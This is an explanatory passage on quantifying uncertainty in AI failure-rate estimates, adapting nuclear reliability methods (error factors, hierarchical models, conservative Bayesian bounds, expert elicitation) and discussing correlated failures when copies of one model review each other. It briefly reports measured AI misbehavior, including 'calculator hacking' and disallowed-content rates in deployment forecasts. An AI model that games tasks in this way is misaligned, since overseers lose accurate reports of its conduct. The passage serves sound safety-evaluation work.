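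To include such a bias, the tester multiplies the median and also widens the band. If the rate in deployment is typically twice the test rate, still with an error factor of 5, the median becomes 0.006, the band 0.0008 to 0.043 and the mean 0.012. If the company's limit is 0.01, the chance that the rate exceeds it rises from 16% to 34%.

Widening the band around the old median is a poor substitute. The band would need an error factor of about 14 to reach 0.043, which would also push its lower end down to 0.0002. Evidence that the test underestimates failures would then make very low failure rates look more plausible.

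The test rate can also be biased upward. If the tester chose prompts because they had made earlier models fail, the failure rate in ordinary use is probably far below the test rate.

### A table of fixed factors

The factors of 3 and 5 in the example could come from a standard table like the one in the THERP handbook. An AI version would list changes such as a new harness, a new grader or a move from test prompts to real users, with a typical multiplier and error factor for each.

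This method costs almost nothing, so it suits a small company that can't afford to test ten harnesses. It also treats developers equally, because none of them can get a narrower band by sounding more certain.

Existing data could fill one row of the table. For the 27 forecasts of disallowed content, the multiplier is 1.4 and the spread around it corresponds to an error factor of about 2.5. The row would apply only to disallowed content in replayed ChatGPT conversations. The forecast for calculator hacking was too low by a factor of 21, about five standard deviations from the typical miss for disallowed content, so using the same row for both would have been badly wrong.

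AI models also change much faster than control rooms, so an AI table could be out of date after one release. Whoever writes the first version will have to guess most of its entries, as Swain and Guttmann did. In the worked example, the two assumed factors account for 97% of the variance. Users can easily mistake assumed values for measurements once they are in a table.

### A hierarchical model of the settings

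A tester can spread the trials over several settings to estimate the factor for settings instead of assuming it. Suppose the 10,000 trials are divided equally among ten combinations of harness and prompt, and the failures in each are 0, 0, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 6 and 9, which still total 30. If all ten settings had the same failure rate, the variance of these counts would be about 3, but it is 7.8. Chance would produce a spread this large less than 1% of the time, so the settings probably do differ. The extra variance corresponds to an error factor of about 2.9 between settings.

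A hierarchical model estimates the failure rate in each setting and the spread between settings together. It treats each setting's rate as a draw from a wider distribution, like Greco and colleagues' model for control-room crews. It also pulls extreme results towards the average, an effect called partial pooling. In this example, it estimates a rate of about 0.0012 instead of zero for a setting without failures, and about 0.0067 instead of 0.009 for the setting with nine failures.

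The width of the band depends on what the tester wants to predict. The average rate over settings like these has an error factor of about 1.7. The rate in one new setting has an error factor of about 3.7, because the new setting could be unusually good or bad. A company about to adopt a new harness needs the second figure, the prediction interval. Using 3.7 instead of the assumed factor of 3 raises the total error factor from 7.2 to about 8.

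The number of settings matters more than the number of trials. If the tester measures the rate exactly in *n* settings and the logarithms of the rates have standard deviation *s*, the error factor for a new setting is

EF = exp(*t* *s* √(1 + 1/*n*)),

where *t* is the 95th percentile of Student's *t* distribution with *n* − 1 degrees of freedom. It replaces 1.645 because the tester has to estimate the spread from only a few settings. The table uses an observed spread equivalent to an error factor of 3.

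| Settings tested | Error factor for a new setting |
|---|---|
| 2 | 175 |
| 3 | 9.5 |
| 5 | 4.8 |
| 10 | 3.6 |
| 20 | 3.3 |

Two harnesses are therefore enough to show that the harness matters, but not to predict what a third will do.

*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) describes software from the UK's AI Security Institute that fits hierarchical models. In one example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answers 47% of 1,257 coding questions and 84% of 6,768 reasoning questions correctly. Pooling all the answers gives 78%, which is closer to the reasoning score because there are more reasoning questions. The hierarchical estimate is midway between the two subjects' scores, and its interval includes both.

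With so few groups, the prior has a large influence. The model in this example assumes that the standard deviation between subjects is probably below 0.2 on the log-odds scale, although the two results differ by about 1.8. There are enough answers to estimate each subject well, but a prediction for a third subject would depend heavily on that assumption. Luettgau and colleagues answer the general objection that priors are subjective by arguing that a stated prior is at least open to criticism. They also advise checking whether the prior implies plausible results before looking at the data.

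A small pilot can show which conditions are worth varying. Messing had three AI judges rate 141 answers from four models on a safety benchmark. The choice of judge accounted for 44% of the variance of the estimated rate, and disagreement between judges about particular answers accounted for another 17%. Prompt wording accounted for less than 0.5%. Using three judges and three prompts cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. The largest design cost 120 times as much and cut the error by only another 5%.

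In Messing's safety and political examples, the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% too small. Correcting for this makes an interval 2.1 to 3.3 times as wide. Applied on a log scale, the same correction would raise the sampling error factor from 1.4 to between about 2 and 3, so the assumed factor of 3 for settings is not excessive. However, about 6% of the answers in the safety example were unsafe, and the spread could be different for rarer failures.

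A hierarchical model is the best of the five approaches when the new setting resembles those already tested, but its interval depends on that resemblance. We can infer little about what millions of users will do from ten harnesses that the tester set up, so the hierarchical model can replace the factor of 3 but not the factor of 5.

### A cautious upper bound

A regulator who only wants to know whether a system is safe enough doesn't need the lower end of the band. In the worked example, the tester could report that the failure rate is below 0.022 with 95% probability.

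If the lognormal assumptions are right, multiplying the three upper factors, 1.4, 3 and 5, gives a bound much higher than the evidence supports, because it treats all three as taking their upper values at once. The resulting bound is 0.063, and the true rate would exceed it only 0.6% of the time.

Upper bounds are most useful when there are no failures. Suppose none of the 30 failures in the example was severe. The usual 95% bound on the rate of severe failures is 3/10,000, or 0.0003, and the Jeffreys prior gives 0.00019. *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* (2020) warns that Jeffreys and uniform priors can be dangerously optimistic when failures are rare or absent, because they add assumptions that nobody has justified.

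With conservative Bayesian inference, assessors need to state only beliefs they can defend. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Robots Deployed in Extreme Environments* (2018) gives the example of an assessor who is 90% confident that the probability of a catastrophic failure is below 0.001. Many priors fit that statement. The method, which Bishop and colleagues developed for safety-critical software, uses whichever of them gives the least favorable result.

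In a simple case, this worst prior is easy to find. The assessor has confidence *θ* that the failure rate is at most *a*, and wants to claim that it is at most some larger value *b*. In the worst case, all the favorable belief sits exactly at *a*, where a clean record is least likely, and all the unfavorable belief sits just above *b*, where a clean record is most likely. After *n* trials without a failure, confidence in the claim is at least

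*θ*(1 − *a*)^*n* / [*θ*(1 − *a*)^*n* + (1 − *θ*)(1 − *b*)^*n*].

If the assessor was 90% confident in a limit of 0.0001, then 10,000 clean trials support a 95% bound of about 0.00017. If the assessor was only 50% confident, the bound is about 0.0004, which is higher than the usual 0.0003. No number of clean trials raises confidence in the original limit, because the true rate could be just above it.

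The method can also allow for tests that may not be independent, as proposed in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) and *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022). This would be useful for AI tests that run the same tasks many times.

This caution requires a prior that nobody believes. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) describes the worst priors in its examples as "degenerate". The method can also break down once failures occur. If the assessor says only that the rate is probably below 0.01, the worst prior puts all of that belief at zero. A single failure then rules out a rate of zero, leaving only the belief that the rate is 0.01 or higher. To use the 30 failures in the worked example, the assessor would also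 have to state a lower limit on the rate.

Williams and colleagues set an upper bound on the rate of any kind of misbehavior that nobody had yet identified. In about 700,000 conversations with GPT-5.4, a new kind with a rate of 2.9 per 100,000 answers would appear about 20 times on average, and at least ten times with 99.5% probability. The bound relies on their audit having found no new kind, and assumes that the audit never misses a kind that appears ten times. The only evidence for this assumption is that the audit would have caught calculator hacking, which was fairly common.

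### Distributions from experts

Test data and cautious bounds provide little information about a kind of use that has never happened. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) argues that early AI risk models must rely heavily on experts because many of the risks have no precedent, and notes that the NRC does the same for nuclear plants.

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) uses the IDEA protocol, in which experts investigate a question, discuss it, make estimates and combine them. Each expert gives a lowest and a highest plausible value, a best guess, and then their confidence that the truth lies between the two limits. Stating this confidence is useful because an expert may not mean the limits as a 90% interval.

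Suppose an expert thinks the failure rate in deployment will be twice the test rate, with plausible limits of half and eight times the test rate, and is 70% confident that the true rate lies between them. Each limit differs from the best guess by a factor of 4. For a lognormal distribution, a 90% interval is 1.59 times as wide as a 70% interval on a log scale, so the error factor is 4^1.59, or about 9. An analyst who mistook the expert's limits for a 90% interval would use an error factor of 4. Replacing the assumed factor of 5 in the worked example with 9 gives a total error factor of 12, a band from 0.0005 to 0.07 and a mean of about 0.019.

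An analyst who asks experts for an interval also has to tell them which uncertainty it should cover. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, the experts' intervals represent their doubt about a parameter, not how much the parameter varies. An analyst predicting the failure rate at one company would have to add the variation between companies to that doubt.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) applies elicitation to whole attack scenarios. Nine cybersecurity experts estimated how much AI helps attackers. Language models produced more estimates, which one expert checked for implausible values. The researchers then fitted distributions to the estimates and combined them by Monte Carlo simulation, much as a PRA does.

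Experts can account for details that no table or test covers, such as a company's plan to give a model access to its payment system. But they are usually overconfident. Adding language models doesn't necessarily add independent opinions, since ten estimates from one model can all contain the same mistake.

### Declining to give a number

Sometimes the evidence is too weak to set any band. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) describes *evalstats*, a statistics package for AI tests that reports no statistics for fewer than 15 test items. To correct an AI judge with human labels, the package also requires at least 15 labels.

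Counting trials is the wrong test for a rare failure, although a fixed minimum is easy to apply and hard to dispute. If the failure rate is 0.003, a tester who runs 15 trials has a 96% chance of seeing no failures. The 10,000 trials in the worked example easily pass the minimum, but nearly all of the uncertainty comes from changes that the trials did not cover.

A better reason to decline is that the tester has no defensible way to set one of the factors, as with attacks that nobody has invented yet or extremely rare catastrophes. Williams and colleagues give the example of a failure that happens once in 10 million conversations. A simulation of a million conversations would have less than a 10% chance of including one. A larger simulation would help only if the new model is used in roughly the same way as the old one.

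An inconveniently wide band can still be worth giving. Greco and colleagues consider an error factor of 10 too large to be of much practical use in HRA, but a band's usefulness depends on the decision. The band in the worked example doesn't show whether the failure rate is below 0.003, but it is good evidence that the rate is below 0.05, because the chance of exceeding 0.05 is only about 1%.

A tester who can't estimate the failure rate under attack can still report the rate and sampling interval for the tested conditions, and say that they don't apply to attacks. Without that caveat, readers may use the test result as the failure rate under attack.

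### Copies of one model

Users have to be careful when they apply a band from any of these methods to many copies of a model. Suppose a company runs 1,000 copies in the same harness and gives each one ten tasks. At the mean rate of 0.006, the expected number of failures is about 62.

If the workers were 1,000 people with error rates drawn independently from the distribution in the worked example, high and low rates would largely cancel out, and the total number of errors would be between about 48 and 76 nine times out of ten. But copies of one model all have the same failure rate. The company will see about four failures if that rate is at the bottom of the band and about 217 if it is at the top. Adding more copies does not narrow this range in percentage terms.

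Uncertainty about the failure rate applies in full to every identical copy of a model, whereas human crews can have part of it in common. If the copies run in different harnesses, some of the variation between settings will average out, but the uncertainty about the model itself will remain.

The same problem, which PRA analysts call state-of-knowledge correlation, makes repeated checks less effective. With the band in the worked example, the chance that two copies of the same model both fail is about four times the square of the mean rate, even if they work on unrelated tasks.

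If the copies work on the same task, the result can be much worse. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) measured correlations of 0.59 to 0.95 between repeated runs by the same model on a programming benchmark. Suppose a failure with an average rate of 0.003 had a correlation *ρ* of 0.59 between runs. After one run fails, the chance that a second run of the same task also fails is

0.003 + *ρ*(1 − 0.003) ≈ 0.59.

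Both runs would fail about 1,800 times in a million, compared with nine times in a million if they were independent. Reviewing an answer differs from producing it again, so the correlation for a reviewer could be lower. A company that relies on a second copy as a safeguard should measure this directly by counting how often the first copy fails and the reviewer misses the failure. It should do the same for a reviewing model from another company, because different models can miss the same errors.

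### What to report

NIST's *New Report* on statistical models recommends that evaluators disclose the assumptions behind their analysis. For a failure rate with an uncertainty band, readers need enough detail to recalculate the band if they disagree with part of it. In the worked example, without the upward bias, the report could state:

- **Percentiles:** 5th percentile 0.0004, median 0.003 and 95th percentile 0.022, with a mean of 0.006, based on 30 failures in 10,000 trials.
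- **Population of settings:** ordinary customer use of this model version in harnesses similar to the tested one, excluding deliberate attacks.
- **Sources included:** sampling, a change of harness, and the step from test prompts to real users. Errors by the grader are not included.
- **Basis of each width:** the failure count for the factor of 1.4; assumptions for the factors of 3 and 5.
- **Past coverage:** none, because the tester has not yet compared any earlier bands with outcomes.

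The fourth item is worth including because it would make many bands look less impressive. A reader who thinks the deployment factor should be 10 instead of 5 can substitute 10 and get a total error factor of about 13.

The report should also keep the original counts. Williams and colleagues found that they had copied one of the previous model's rates into their registered forecasts as 74 per 100,000 answers instead of 267.7. The mistake changed the rate by more than an error factor of 3, and they could correct it because they still had the data.

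### How many outcomes it takes to check coverage

To build a record of coverage, the tester has to set each band before seeing the outcome, then count how often the actual rate falls outside it. A simple rule is to reject a claim of 90% coverage if that many misses or more would occur only about 5% of the time when the claim is true. The table shows how often this rule would reject the claim when the true coverage is only 70%.

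| Forecast-and-outcome pairs | Reject at this many misses | False alarm if coverage is 90% | Detection if coverage is 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 1% | 35% |
| 20 | 5 | 4% | 76% |
| 25 | 6 | 3% | 81% |
| 40 | 8 | 4% | 94% |

About 25 independent pairs are therefore enough for a reasonable test and 40 for a good one. Ten are too few.

OpenAI's 27 forecasts of disallowed content seem to meet this requirement. An error factor of 3 around each forecast would have covered 24 of the outcomes, or 89%. All three misses were underestimates, which again suggests correcting the median before widening the band. But the factor of 3 was chosen after seeing the outcomes, which makes the coverage look better than it would if the factor had been set in advance. The pairs of forecasts and outcomes are also not independent, because they cover the same nine categories and each release affects all nine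 at once.

Suppose a release produces 20 pairs and the correlation between misses within it is 0.2. The design effect is 4.8, so the 20 pairs carry about as much information as four independent pairs. A developer would need about ten releases to match 40 independent pairs. Several developers could build the record faster by publishing their forecasts and outcomes in the same format.

The outcomes must also include enough failures to test the band. If a developer finds only two failures after release, the actual rate is uncertain by more than a factor of 3, and the observed rate may fall outside the band by chance.

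Scoring testers on coverage alone would reward them for making their bands very wide. The interval score counters this by adding the width of the band to a penalty for any miss, so lower scores are better. For a 90% interval, the penalty is 20 times the distance between the outcome and the nearer end of the band. On a natural log scale, the band in the worked example is about 4.0 wide, and a band with an error factor of 3 is 2.2 wide. If the actual rate is 0.005, both bands contain it and the narrower one scores better. If the actual rate is 0.03, both bands miss it, and the wider one scores about 10 while the narrower one scores about 26.

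Williams and colleagues used a different score for their formal tests, based on how probable each forecast made the observed number of failures. This score is sound for comparing forecasts of a single rate, but common failures dominate the total. A twentyfold underestimate of a failure that happens once in a million answers adds only a hundredth as much as the same mistake about one that happens once in 10,000. Scoring on a logarithmic scale weights both mistakes equally, so it is more suitable when the rare failures do the most harm.
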